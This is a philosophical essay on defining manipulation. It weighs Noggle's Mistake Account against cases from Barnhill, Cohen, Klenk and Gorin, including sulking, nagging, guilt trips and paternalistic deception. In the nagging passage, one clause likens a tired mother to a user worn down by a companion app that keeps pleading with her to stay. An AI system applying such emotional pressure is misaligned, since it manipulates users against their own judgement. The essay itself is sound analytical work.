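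Noggle could reply that Egon, like the racist, is something worse than a manipulator. He says something similar about children who sulk because they sincerely believe that their wishes matter more than other people's. But this reply does not help with another of Werner's cases. One day, out of professional habit, the principal treats the student with respect and teaches her something useful, though he still believes it would be better for her to remain ignorant. He is deliberately moving her away from what he thinks is her ideal condition, so Noggle's account seems to imply that he manipulates her by teaching her well. That is hard to believe, and calling him something worse than a manipulator would not make it more acceptable.

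### How much effort must the influencer make?

These cases raise a question that Noggle leaves open, which is when an opinion counts as being about the target's ideal condition. Egon says he knows what is ideal for other people, but his opinions seem to be about himself. Werner compares them to a supposed biography of David Hume that describes the life of Aretha Franklin. We would not take the author's word that the book was about Hume, and we would need to know something about Hume's life to reject the claim. He argues that we likewise cannot tell whether someone has a view about what is good for another person without asking whether the view is at least plausible.

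The problem also affects influencers with good intentions. Suppose a man who thinks ambition is vulgar wants to talk a friend out of seeking a promotion. He could ask how much he would want the job in her circumstances, or how much he would want it if he also had her hopes and values. If he imagines only her circumstances, he may learn very little about her. If he takes on all her values, he is no longer applying his own ideals, and the influencer-relative standard has almost become the target-relative one. Werner objects that Noggle tells the man to follow his own ideals and also to judge what is ideal for her, without saying how to combine the two.

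Werner proposes that an influencer who cares about not manipulating others must try to understand the target's point of view. He should consider how her situation and interests differ from his, be aware of his own limitations, discuss her reasons openly with her, and leave room for commitments that she cannot justify by argument. Werner admits that this list is sketchy. It handles the cases of Egon and the principal, since neither makes this effort, but it may be too demanding. An aunt who tearfully begs her nephew not to take up motorcycling, without thinking about why he wants to, hasn't made the effort either. She is inconsiderate, but if she is sincerely frightened for him, it would be harsh to call her a manipulator.

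### The objective standard and ordinary usage

Hanna avoids these difficulties by asking whether the influence in fact makes the target's deliberation worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein's 2016 book on the ethics of influence also supports an objective standard. On this view the racist, the sincere advertiser and Egon can all be manipulators, because the fears and desires they produce are faulty regardless of what the influencers think. The principal does not manipulate his student by teaching her well.

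A drawback of an objective standard is that people could manipulate each other in complete good faith. Imagine two sisters who have both thought hard about mourning and agree that a widow should grieve intensely for years. One is widowed, and the other helps to sustain her grief. If they are wrong about how long grief should last, an objective standard may imply that the second sister is manipulating the first. Werner finds such results counterintuitive. He also thinks Noggle was right to doubt that every emotion has an objectively correct level. Grief is a good example of an emotion that may not have one.

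Noggle has moved partway towards the objective standard. In a 2018 paper on nudges (subtle, non-coercive attempts to steer people's choices), he suggested using the influencer's ideals to judge whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective ideals to decide questions of public policy, such as whether healthcare professionals should use nudges. Werner objects that this gives "manipulation" two meanings with no systematic link between them. In 2020 Noggle proposed an early version of the Mistake Account, on which a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake. Werner reads that paper as neutral about who decides what is a mistake. But Noggle presents it as an extension of his 1996 view, so he may still favour the influencer's opinion.

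According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill's published view is that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. An example in her draft illustrates this, although she uses it for another purpose. A critic called the film director Lars von Trier cheaply manipulative, but Barnhill found his films very sad, not manipulative. She explains such disputes as disagreements about whether a film makes viewers sadder than they should be. She and her friends disagreed in the same way about Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches. She thought some were hollow and produced unwarranted hope, while most of her friends thought the hope was appropriate.

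The people in these arguments disagreed about how sad or hopeful the audience ought to be, as people applying an objective standard would. If they had been applying only the influencer-relative standard, they could have settled the arguments by finding out what von Trier and Obama believed. On the other hand, when someone accuses a colleague of being manipulative, the colleague's reply that he meant every word is usually relevant.

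Part of the explanation may be that we have two words for false statements and only one for faulty emotional influence. A man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat speaks falsely, but he doesn't lie. We have no such distinction for a man who sincerely stirs up a groundless fear, so we call both him and the insincere fearmonger "manipulative". If so, Noggle's division between the 1996 and 2018 uses is less damaging than Werner thinks. We can use the influencer's ideals to judge whether he acted in bad faith, and objective ideals to judge whether his influence was bad for the target's thinking. These judgments can differ for the same advertisement.

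### Barnhill's cases

In her draft, Barnhill accepts the influencer-relative standard and asks which departures from the ideal count as manipulation. Noggle's idea deals well with the several cases she presents in pairs.

In Guilt Trip, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father Mike thinks she should save the money, but he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In Guilt Talk, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels guilty and gives it back. Barnhill counts only Guilt Trip as manipulation, because the guilt is excessive only in that case. But Barnhill is using the influencer-relative standard, so she has to add that Mike himself thinks the guilt is excessive. Many readers will have judged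 it a guilt trip before they reach that detail.

In one of the two Cookies cases, someone selling a house bakes cookies before an open day, knowing that the smell will make buyers more likely to bid. In the other, a baker puts fresh cookies by an open window to draw in people passing by. The smell is a fine reason to buy a cookie but a bad reason to buy a house, so the seller is manipulating people and the baker is not. Flirting can likewise be harmless when it is part of asking someone on a date, because attraction is a sensible reason to say yes.

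Barnhill first makes a small change to the definition. Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt, but she prefers to define manipulation itself, which requires success. Her second change comes from a case she calls Ecstasy. Mike secretly gives Janice the drug, which makes her agreeable, and she cancels her ticket. He has damaged her emotions and her deliberation, but Barnhill does not think that drugging is a manipulative kind of influence, so she requires the influencer to act "directly" on the target's beliefs, desires or emotions. She admits that "directly" is imprecise, since it has to exclude the drug but include the smell of cookies, and she asks her audience for suggestions.

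One could ask whether the influencer gives the target something to respond to. House buyers smell the cookies and respond to the smell, though they give it too much weight. The ecstasy would make Janice agreeable whatever she saw, smelled or heard. This test would make Barnhill's exclusion of drugging fairly natural, because tricking someone seems to involve presenting her with something that she responds to in the wrong way.

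Barnhill changes her account again because of a case called Fire Sale. You and a stranger grab the same cheap coat at a clearance sale. He stares at you angrily and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" You don't believe he will hurt you, but you are intimidated and let go. Your fear is out of proportion to the danger, and he caused it deliberately, but Barnhill thinks this is intimidation, not manipulation. She cites the political theorist Robert Goodin, who says that manipulation undermines resistance while intimidation overcomes it. She also thinks simply lying to someone isn't manipulation. She found no principle that excludes both, so she adds a clause saying that manipulation does not work by lying or by simply overpowering the target's will.

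### Stoking self-interest

The remaining changes come from cases about President George W. Bush. Barnhill stresses that they are fictional, though a passage in the journalist Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side* inspired them. The first is a case of manipulation. Bush is unsure whether to approve torture and illegal wiretapping and invade Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney plays on Bush's image of himself as a tough cowboy by telling him he is the kind of man who makes decisions others lack the courage to make. Bush, who is insecure about his toughness, approves the policies.

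In the second case, the political adviser Karl Rove tells Bush that tough-looking decisions will make him popular and get him re-elected. Bush wants to be re-elected, so he approves the same policies. Invading a country to keep one's job is excessively self-interested, and Barnhill stipulates that Rove knows this. Yet she thinks Rove is only giving information and advice. The case puzzles her because it is a mirror image of Guilt Trip. Janice feels too much guilt and neglects her own interests, whereas Bush feels too little guilt and pursues his interests too far. Both fall short of the ideal, but only Janice seems to be manipulated.

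Barnhill first considers adding the condition that a manipulated person does not act in her own best interests. She rejects this because of a case she calls Medicine. A stubborn patient refuses to take his heart medicine, and a nurse gets him to take it by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Taking the medicine benefits him, but Barnhill still counts the nurse's flirting as manipulation.

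She then tries a simple exception, that making someone more self-interested is never manipulation. That would explain why Rove isn't a manipulator and the nurse is. But in her next case, Bush, a Yale man, feels intense competitive malice towards Princeton graduates, and Rove motivates him to fight for re-election by reminding him that his likely opponent went to Princeton. Barnhill says this seems manipulative if the malice is a hot emotion that Bush can't fully control, but not if it is cold and under his control. She explains the difference by saying that controlled malice is likely to serve a person's interests, while acting out of control typically doesn't.

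In a last variation, Rove is secretly working for the opponent. He stirs up the same cold malice before a debate so that voters will see it and abandon Bush. Cold malice may usually be useful to a politician, but here it will harm him, so Barnhill adds a clause about the present situation. Her final definition amounts to this:

*To manipulate someone is to influence her beliefs, desires or emotions intentionally and directly, so that she falls short of what the manipulator considers ideal, in a way that typically does not serve her interests or probably will not serve them this time.*

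The word "typically" means the account can still cover the nurse's case. Making medical decisions to please someone charming usually does people no good, even though it helps this patient. Manipulation can therefore benefit its target, as long as it works through a kind of failing that is usually bad for people.

Barnhill's 2014 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is nearly the same but leaves out two things. It omits the word "intentionally", so it allows for unintended manipulation. It also refers to ideals without specifying whose they are, which fits her view that ordinary usage is inconsistent on that point. This second omission makes Guilt Trip simpler, because if Janice's guilt is actually excessive, we can count the case as manipulation without first establishing what Mike thinks. Her 2014 chapter also describes Maria, an extreme narcissist with no opinion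 about what is ideal for anyone else. A purely influencer-relative standard could never classify Maria as a manipulator. Werner still reads the chapter as a modified version of Noggle's view, with the target's real self-interest as an additional test.

### Weakness, and whether the exclusions are ad hoc

Barnhill admits that her definition is cumbersome and doesn't sound much like what people mean by manipulation, so she restates it using Rudinow's idea of weakness. On this version, to manipulate someone is to intentionally make her give in to a weakness. A weakness is a trait that makes a person likely to fall short of ideals in a way that is typically bad for her, as vanity does when someone flatters her.

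A trait that is normally useful can be a weakness in a particular situation, and a manipulator may create that situation. In Barnhill's example, a member of Congress gives a speech full of programmes most citizens have never heard of and acronyms nobody outside government knows. She then shows a chart with a single red line pointing downwards and announces that the economy will tank if the bill passes. Looking for a simple way to organize a mass of information is normally sensible, but she has overloaded her listeners so that this habit will lead them to accept her interpretation.

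The restatement makes the self-interest clause look less arbitrary, because we don't usually call ambition a weakness, even when it leads someone to do terrible things. It also explains why Cheney seems more manipulative than Rove, because Cheney uses an insecurity that Bush would be better off without. But once a useful trait counts as a weakness whenever someone exploits it, the idea excludes very little. Trust in the police is usually good, for example, but the swindler in Noggle's first case turned it into a weakness just by pretending to be a policeman.

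The self-interest clause is probably unnecessary. Rove tells Bush, who already wants re-election too much, something true about his chances. Noggle counts influence as manipulative only if the influencer tries to make someone fall further short of the ideal than he already does, and Rove may just be directing an ambition Bush already has. If Rove did make Bush fall further short, by describing the humiliation of defeat every night until Bush could think of nothing else, that would sound like manipulation, even if the resulting panic helped Bush win.

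The word "typically" is also a problem, because whether an act counts as manipulation can depend on how we describe it. When Satan makes Christ hungrier, he strengthens a desire to eat, which usually serves a starving man's interests. Under that description, the temptation may not be manipulation. But Satan is also trying to get Christ to act against his own judgement, which typically does not serve people's interests, and under that description it is manipulation. Barnhill would presumably choose the second description, since she lists traits that make us weak-willed among the weaknesses, but she gives no rule for choosing.

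The weakest part of Barnhill's account is its exclusion of lying and intimidation, which she expects readers to find "objectionably ad hoc". She replies that a core concept of manipulation might include both, but that they are so common and distinctive that ordinary language has given them their own names. Similarly, a thumb is arguably a finger, but someone who has hurt his thumb will not usually say he has hurt a finger. This defence explains why we rarely call a lie "manipulation", but it doesn't show that doing so would be false. If the core concept includes lying, Noggle was right about the concept, and Barnhill has only described how we talk.

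Her later definitions, the final one in the draft and the one published in 2014, also omit the exclusions for lying and overpowering someone's will. Taken literally, both seem to cover Fire Sale, since it is not typically in our interest to give up things we want because of groundless fear, and they cover most lies for much the same reason.

### Is lying a form of manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about how manipulation and deception are related. Goodin held that all manipulation is deceptive. Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville instead agree with Noggle that deception is one kind of manipulation, and they identify it with covert manipulation.

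Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, distinguishes manipulation from deception by how each leads someone's judgement astray. A deceiver leaves the victim's judgement working normally but feeds it false information. A manipulator who misleads without deceiving makes the victim's judgement work badly. In one of his examples, which is very close to Barnhill's house seller, you make your home smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. You have told them nothing false, and they will get exactly the house they saw, but you have interfered with how they judge it. Cohen nonetheless favours the view that deception is a kind of manipulation, though he thinks nothing substantial in his argument depends on it.

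By 2023, when he published *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen had concluded that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. One of his counterexamples is Larry, who loves inventing believable stories and tells them to people who expect the truth, without caring what effect the stories have. Cohen thinks that Larry deceives his listeners but does not manipulate them, because he isn't trying to influence them. The example poses little problem for Noggle, who defines lying as an attempt to make someone believe something, because Larry makes no such attempt.

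Cohen's other example is harder for Noggle. A passer-by asks Smith, who has woken up in a bad mood, whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but telling the truth might lead to another question, so he says "No clue!" and the passer-by walks on. Smith has deliberately given him a false belief, which is enough for manipulation on Noggle's account. Cohen thinks that few people would call this manipulation, because the word brings to mind pulling someone's levers or pushing his buttons, and Smith only wanted to be left alone.

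Barnhill could use Cohen's earlier distinction to make her exclusion of lying less arbitrary. She could say that manipulation has to damage the way a person thinks or feels, and that a plain lie only gives the person bad information. This would deal with Smith and still count most of what Iago does as manipulation, since his hints change how Othello weighs evidence. It would also mean that Noggle's swindler only deceives his victim, because her reasoning was good and only her information was false. People who regard the swindler as an obvious manipulator will find that result unacceptable.

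Whether lying is manipulation also affects the choice between standards. Noggle's first argument for using the influencer's ideals assumed that deceptive manipulation and lying are the same thing. If a plain lie isn't manipulation, the liar's beliefs no longer settle which standard applies even to manipulation through false beliefs, and there is less reason to extend the influencer's ideals to fear, guilt and hope.

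## Are nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail forms of trickery?

Noggle's definition may be too broad, since it counts a grumpy man's lie to a passer-by as manipulation. It may also be too narrow, because people readily call some tactics manipulative that do not seem to involve any trick. In one of the eight cases in Noggle's 1996 paper, an adult who doesn't get his way sulks until a friend gives in. The friend already knew he was upset, so he learns nothing new from the sulking, let alone anything false. A teenager who asks for a phone every evening for a month need not deceive anybody either. An emotional blackmailer also need not deceive his target. He makes it clear that he will withdraw his friendship, or become unpleasant to be around, unless he gets what he wants, and the target can see exactly what he is doing and give in anyway.

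Some philosophers deny that nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail are manipulation. Werner reports that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum classify open influence as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a middle position. She holds that a very small amount of dishonesty may be enough to make a show of emotion manipulative, so a man who acts slightly more hurt than he is might be manipulating someone.

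Sulking doesn't fit easily into either of Susser and colleagues' categories. It isn't coercion, because the friend could have held out without much difficulty, and it doesn't look like persuasion, because a man who stares silently out of the window offers no argument. Baron's suggestion covers sulkers who exaggerate how upset they are, but not the many who are as upset as they look.

### Pressure short of coercion

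In a 1986 book on informed consent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who has made it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but the doctor intimidates him, and he agrees because he thinks it will improve their relationship. He could refuse, though it would be awkward. They place this case between taking the drug because of good arguments and taking it under coercion, and they call such in-between cases manipulation.

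Joel Feinberg similarly used a "spectrum of force" to arrange ways of getting people to act, from outright compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. Kligman and Culver hold that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince someone in good faith and instead puts calculated pressure on what he takes to be the "manipulable features" of her motivation.

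Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure easily explain why nagging and sulking seem manipulative, since both make it unpleasant to refuse without making it impossible. According to the encyclopedia, most defenders of these accounts claim only that some manipulation is pressure. They are wise not to claim more, because some manipulation involves no pressure. Cohen gives the example of someone who mentions an option first because he knows that the order affects what people choose.

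Even where there is pressure, we cannot tell from its strength what kind of influence is being used. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for them. You may find the offer far harder to resist than the threat, but we would normally call only the threat coercion. Cohen also points out that "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" could be a fair reminder of the consequences, a way of applying pressure or a threat, depending on how the couple understand each other.

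A similar problem arises at the lower end of the scale. A library that fines people for late books makes it costly to keep them, but it doesn't manipulate its readers. Kligman and Culver could answer that a fine doesn't work on the manipulable features of anyone's motivation, but then they need to say which features those are. Klenk complains that "pressuring" itself still needs an analysis, and that without one it remains unclear what happens in a case of peer pressure.

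### Hansel's sulk

In 1996 Noggle tried to show that sulking violates one of his ideals after all. In his example, Hansel wants to go out for Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed that taking turns is fair, and last time they went where Hansel wanted, so tonight is Gretel's turn. Hansel accepts this but sulks anyway.

He may not be trying to change any of Gretel's beliefs, because she already knows what he would prefer. According to Noggle, he is playing on her sympathy so that his wishes will stand out more than their relevance warrants and she will give them more weight than they deserve on her night. He also knows it is her turn, which matters because Noggle does not count sincere sulkers as manipulators.

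This is a good description of one kind of sulking, but it depends on Gretel feeling sorry for Hansel. Suppose she feels no sympathy. She thinks he is being childish, and she gives his wish for Chinese food exactly the weight it deserves. She gives in because she doesn't want to spend the evening with a man who won't speak. His mood counts heavily in her decision, but it is relevant to what sort of evening she will have. The patient who fears his doctor's displeasure may likewise be right about how the doctor will react. Neither Gretel nor the patient has an emotion that is obviously out of proportion.

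### Playing on a weakness, and other combinations

In his 1978 paper, Rudinow first defined attempting to manipulate someone as trying to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness that he thinks will leave the target unable to resist. That made the separate mention of pressure unnecessary, so his final definition refers only to deception and to playing on a supposed weakness.

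This deals well with the library's fines, which don't rely on any weakness in its readers. It also covers Hansel's sulking if he knows that Gretel cannot bear silence. But Gretel may have no such weakness and simply dislike eating with someone who is sulking, as most people do. If that ordinary dislike counts as a weakness, so does the dislike of fines that the library relies on.

Rudinow's definition also leaves open what deception has in common with playing on a weakness. Several philosophers have followed him in giving either-or definitions of manipulation, and as late as 2018 Noggle allowed that it might have two irreducibly different forms. Klenk objects that a trickery theorist who adds pressure as a separate form loses the theory's main attraction, which was to explain manipulation by a single kind of intention. This makes the theory less attractive but doesn't refute it, since "manipulation"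 could turn out to cover two different things, as "jade" covers two different minerals.

Greenspan suggested that cases of manipulation "have a foot in both" coercion and deception. If every case contained some of each, it would make sense to have one word for them. Many cases do contain both, as when someone who uses peer pressure also exaggerates how strongly the target's friends will disapprove. But according to the encyclopedia, we can easily imagine peer pressure without exaggeration, and misdirection that puts no pressure on anyone.

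The trick might instead lie in what the sulker pretends to be doing, as Belohrad's view of hidden intentions in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019) would suggest. Hansel, for example, might present himself as wounded when he is really bargaining. But Gretel knows what he is after. Cohen adds that concealing our intentions is often not deceptive, since no general rule requires us to disclose them.

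Baron looks for the common element in the manipulator's character. She describes manipulativeness as a vice of going too far in how, and how much, a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as failing to stop a drunk guest from driving home. Both the liar and the nag can be manipulative in this sense. But so can someone who uses coercion, or who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop. According to the encyclopedia, the idea probably can't distinguish these people from manipulators.

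### Giving in against one's own judgement

Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, offers a different solution. He claims that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, against her own judgement. On his account, akrasia is a mistake, just as a false belief is, so trickery and pressure are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake.

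There is a simple argument for the claim about akrasia. Suppose Hansel makes it more unpleasant for Gretel to refuse. If this makes giving in her best option, she has a sufficient reason to give in, and he has changed her mind by changing what her options are worth. If it doesn't, refusing is still her best option, and the pressure can succeed only if she takes the worse one anyway. Noggle identifies manipulative pressure with this second case. In a sentence Cohen quotes, Noggle says it "can only succeed when the target mistakenly chooses the lesser good".

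Noggle's 2025 book keeps this idea and calls it "the Mistake Account". The encyclopedia summarizes it as the view that manipulation influences people by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice. The publisher's description of the book lists nagging and emotional blackmail, alongside gaslighting and flattery, as examples of ordinary manipulation, and says that all forms of ordinary manipulation induce mistakes. So Noggle can't easily dismiss nagging and emotional blackmail as marginal.

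The Mistake Account is closer to the 1996 theory than it may look, because Noggle had already used akrasia there to explain Satan's temptation of Christ. He could have explained Hansel's sulk the same way, by saying that it makes Gretel's desire to escape the silence stronger than her desire to do what she thinks best. Instead, he explained it by Gretel's sympathy. The akrasia explanation also covers an unsympathetic Gretel, provided she thinks she should hold out.

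Nagging is probably the best case for the new account. Suppose a mother has decided that her son should not have a phone until next year. He asks every evening for three weeks, and she says no. On a Friday, when she is tired, she says yes, and by Saturday morning she regrets it. Her reasons for refusing were as good on Friday as before, and she never stopped believing in them. She got tired of acting on them, as a user might when a companion app keeps pleading with her to stay.

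The philosopher Michael Cholbi connects this kind of influence with "ego depletion", the idea that resisting temptation uses up a person's self-control. He thinks manipulators may exploit this to get people to form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. Psychologists dispute how reliable the experiments on ego depletion are, but the mother's story does not depend on them, since people do get tired of saying no.

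Suppose instead that she gave in because she decided on Friday that a phone would do less harm than another month of arguments, and that she still thinks so on Saturday. Then she has acted on her own judgement. In both cases her son asked in the same words, just as often, and hoped for the same result, and most people would describe what he did in the same way.

### Putting numbers on the sulk

Suppose that Gretel values an evening at the Lebanese restaurant at 10 and one at the Chinese restaurant at 6. These numbers include everything she thinks is relevant, such as the fairness of taking turns. If she insists on Lebanese food, Hansel will sulk through dinner, which will cost her *c*. If she gives in, he will cheer up. Holding out is therefore worth 10 − *c* and giving in is worth 6, so she acts against her own judgement by giving in only if

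*10 − c > 6, or c < 4.*

If Hansel's sulking lowers the value of holding out from 10 to 7, she makes a mistake by her own standards when she gives in, and the Mistake Account implies that he has manipulated her. If it lowers the value to 5, giving in is sensible, so she makes no mistake and the account implies that he has not manipulated her.

This is hard to accept, because it means that Hansel would stop manipulating Gretel if he sulked harder. The harsher sulk has the same purpose as the milder one and works in the same way. It differs only in making Gretel's evening more unpleasant, and if anything it seems more manipulative.

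Noggle may have meant to classify the worse sulk as coercion. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Noggle defines manipulative pressure as creating "non-optimalizing incentives" to do something or "non-coercive disincentives" for failing to do it. An incentive is non-optimalizing if it is too weak to make the action the target's best option. The two halves of this definition match only if a disincentive is coercive whenever it is strong enough to make giving in the target's best option. But Gretel is choosing between an evening worth 5 and one worth 6. She could easily hold out on principle, so Hansel's silence is far from coercive by Kligman and Culver's test.

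The numbers also help with another of Cohen's objections, that two incentives can be equally strong although only one of them is manipulative. He mentions that offering someone money might not seem manipulative where offering sex would, and that for some couples the reverse might be true. Suppose that instead of sulking, Hansel offers to pay for dinner if they have Chinese food, and Gretel values this offer at 5. His choice is now worth 11 to her, and her own is still worth 10. The offer and the worse sulk each change the value of one option by 5, and each makes agreeing the rational choice by a margin of 1, without leading her to make a mistake. Yet nobody would object to the offer. The difference seems to be that the offer adds something to her evening, whereas the sulk takes away the pleasant company she could expect from a friend on her own night.

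### Cohen's counterexamples

Cohen's main counterexample, taken from Barnhill, has the same structure as the worse sulk. Your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you are discussing it, your partner asks the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. You correctly judge that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation by pressure, although you see what your partner has done and your decision is rational, even wise.

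In another of Cohen's cases, you are hesitating between two options. A friend knows that you have trouble making decisions and that you will eventually choose the option that is clearly best for you. She is afraid it won't be available for much longer, so she rushes and prods you until you are anxious and irritated and shout that you will take it. Cohen says that she has manipulated you but that you have made no mistake.

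This example is less convincing, because Noggle has two replies. If your anxiety is no greater than the risk of losing the option warrants, he can call your friend a pushy counsellor who has moved you towards what you have most reason to do. If she has made you more anxious than that, she has given you a faulty emotion, and the Mistake Account counts her prodding as manipulation even though you made the right choice.

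Cohen's most general doubt is whether giving in is a mistake even when it looks disproportionate. He argues that social life constantly puts us under pressure, and that a healthy person is ready to let others sway her to some extent. She doubts her own judgement a little, assumes that other people notice things she has missed, and has a sense of when to trust them. He insists that this readiness is not a hidden calculation about how much effort resistance is worth. We therefore can't represent it by assigning giving in a slightly higher value.

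Gretel may be wrong to give in tonight even if she is better off being someone who sometimes gives in to a friend's sulks. Similarly, it is good to be someone who trusts the police, but the swindler's victim still made a mistake. Cohen's argument is more persuasive about people whose judgement is poor. Suppose Gretel thinks she must hold out only because she is too proud ever to lose an argument, and she gives in because, for once, she is fond of Hansel. She has acted against her judgement, but it would be odd to say that he led her into a mistake.

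Noggle writes in the encyclopedia that it "remains to be seen" whether his claim about akrasia will prove convincing, and he refers readers to Cohen's objections. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an exchange between them for September 2026. The exchange includes Noggle's *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), which covers the main elements of the theory, and a response by Cohen. The journal scheduled commentaries by four other authors for March 2027.

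### Klenk's blackmailer and the fraternity house

Klenk offers two counterexamples to the older trickery account that are also useful tests of the newer one. In the first, Mark is a horrible cook and takes rejection badly. He tells his wife, Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Klenk thinks this is a paradigm case of manipulation, although Mark isn't trying to give Carola a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

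Whether Carola makes a mistake depends on details that Klenk does not supply. If Mark means his threat and she believes him, eating a bad lunch is plainly better than letting him hurt himself. Noggle could say this is coercion, since nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse, and many people would agree. If Mark is bluffing and she believes him, she has a false belief and he has tricked her. If she is almost sure he is bluffing but is so frightened that she eats anyway, her fear may be out of proportion. The case is therefore less damaging than Klenk suggests. A smaller threat would be harder for Noggle to explain. If Mark said only that he would be in a bad mood all weekend, and Carola knew from experience that he would be, she could rationally decide to eat the food, and nobody would call it coercion.

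In the other case, Taylor needs a cheap place to stay in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but feels he has to join in to keep his place. As Klenk describes it, nobody is trying to make Taylor drink, so it isn't clear who the manipulator would be. We could add housemates who pressure him by remarking, truthfully, that people who don't drink never last long in the house. If the low rent is worth the hangovers to him, he is not making a mistake by drinking, so the Mistake Account cannot explain why the housemates seem manipulative.

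### Replies open to Noggle

Noggle could argue that people who give in to sulking usually overestimate how bad it will be. Perhaps the silence would really be only 3 units bad for Gretel, but Hansel's expression over the menu makes her dread it as if it would be 5. She then gives in because of an exaggerated fear, which is a faulty mental state, so we don't need akrasia to explain the case. This may be common, but Gretel has sat through many of Hansel's sulks and could estimate this one correctly.

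He could also say that giving in is a mistake in the long run. Suppose Gretel has five more turns to choose, and each sulk would lower the value of her evening by 5. If she gives in every time, her evenings are worth 30 in total. If she holds out and Hansel gives up sulking after two attempts, they are worth 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 10, or 40. A parent who gives in to a nagging child may be making the same mistake, since the child learns that nagging works. This reply probably covers many family cases. It doesn't work if Hansel is moving abroad tomorrow and this is their last dinner together, though his sulking would be no less manipulative.

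The reply that best fits his earlier work is to call the worse sulk "maneuvering" rather than manipulation, because it changes Gretel's situation and not her state of mind. Hansel has made the Lebanese restaurant a worse place to spend the evening, just as the partner in Cohen's example has made staying at home a worse option. Both could have behaved badly without manipulating anyone. Hansel, for instance, is going back on a fair agreement.

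This is consistent, and it is probably what Noggle should say, though it means giving up the claim that nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail are always manipulation. They would be manipulation when they wear someone down or frighten her out of proportion, but not when they only make refusing worse for her. People do not use the word that way, but ordinary usage has not decided other cases either, such as that of the malingerer and the psychiatrist.

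It remains unclear what Hansel has to intend. On the 2020 definition, manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, but Hansel is just trying to get Chinese food. He has no idea whether his silence makes Gretel worse off by 3 or by 5, and he would be equally happy to get his way in either case. If manipulation is instead influence that in fact operates by inducing a mistake, as in the encyclopedia's summary of the 2025 theory, he doesn't need to have thought about whether she is making one. But then whether he manipulates her depends on how well she tolerates silence that evening. If she had slept badly, the same sulk might make her worse off by 5 rather than 3, and Hansel would no longer be manipulating her.

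## Can someone be manipulated with true beliefs and good reasons?

In the cases Gorin raises against Noggle, the influencer offers only sensible advice and sound arguments, and his targets come to believe what is true and do what they have good reason to do. If this can be manipulation, then apparently something other than a faulty state of mind makes it manipulative.

Gorin starts from Mills's remark that manipulators use reasons as levers, so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. He observes that someone who cares only about what works will also use good reasons whenever they work better.

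### The patient liar and the popular candidate

In a case Gorin calls Trust Me, a man plans to lie to a friend in two months. The lie is so outrageous that he doubts she will believe it, so he tries to gain her trust first. He gives her sensible advice, persuades her with sound arguments, tells her truths she can easily check, and criticizes other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if she later read about the plot in his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

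Gorin told the same story without the departure in an earlier draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*. The departure matters because the man's friend would have a reason not to trust him if he were still going to lie. With the departure, he will never get the chance, so she doesn't have that reason.

On an objective standard, it is hard to say which ideal the friend falls short of, because what the man argued was true and her belief that he won't lie to her also turns out to be true. But Noggle uses the influencer-relative standard. During those two months, the man expects to lie to her, so he thinks it would be a mistake for her to rely on him, and he is trying to get her to do it. He is trying to give her a belief he considers false, and on Noggle's definition the attempt is enough for manipulation. His advice about her mortgage, for example, may improve her beliefs about mortgages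 while the same conversation makes her, in his view, more wrong about him. Trust Me is therefore a better objection to an objective standard, such as Hanna's, than to Noggle's account.

In Gorin's Global Warming case, a candidate called Green is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she openly centred her campaign on this. So she asks polling experts what voters care about, adopts the most popular position on every issue except emissions, whether or not she agrees with it, and argues persuasively for these positions. Most of her voters oppose her environmental policies, which she pursues aggressively once in office. Gorin adds that we may suppose the popular policies are also the right ones.

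The voters then have true beliefs about those policies and good reasons to support them. But Green keeps their attention away from the fact about her that would matter most to them. The charity in Noggle's 1996 paper did the same by not mentioning its administrators' pay, which he counted as manipulation because relevant facts deserve attention. If the voters had instead known exactly what Green planned to do about emissions and chosen her anyway because they liked the rest of her programme, they would not obviously have fallen short of any ideal. But it would also be much less clear that she had manipulated them.

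Gorin's more general objection is that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation. He takes Noggle to mean that a manipulator tries to make people behave in ways the manipulator thinks are not supported by reasons, whereas a paternalist tries to make them behave well. But Noggle's ideals are for beliefs, desires and emotions, not for behaviour. In a case from Gorin's own draft, Mildred has dementia and an infection, and her son Nathaniel cannot persuade her to go to hospital. She would go if her husband told her to, but he died years ago. She often mistakes Nathaniel for her husband, so the next time she does, Nathaniel plays along and asks her to go. She does what she has most reason to do, but she does it because Nathaniel has given her the false belief that her husband wants her to. Noggle's account therefore classifies this as manipulation.

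### Klenk's two politicians

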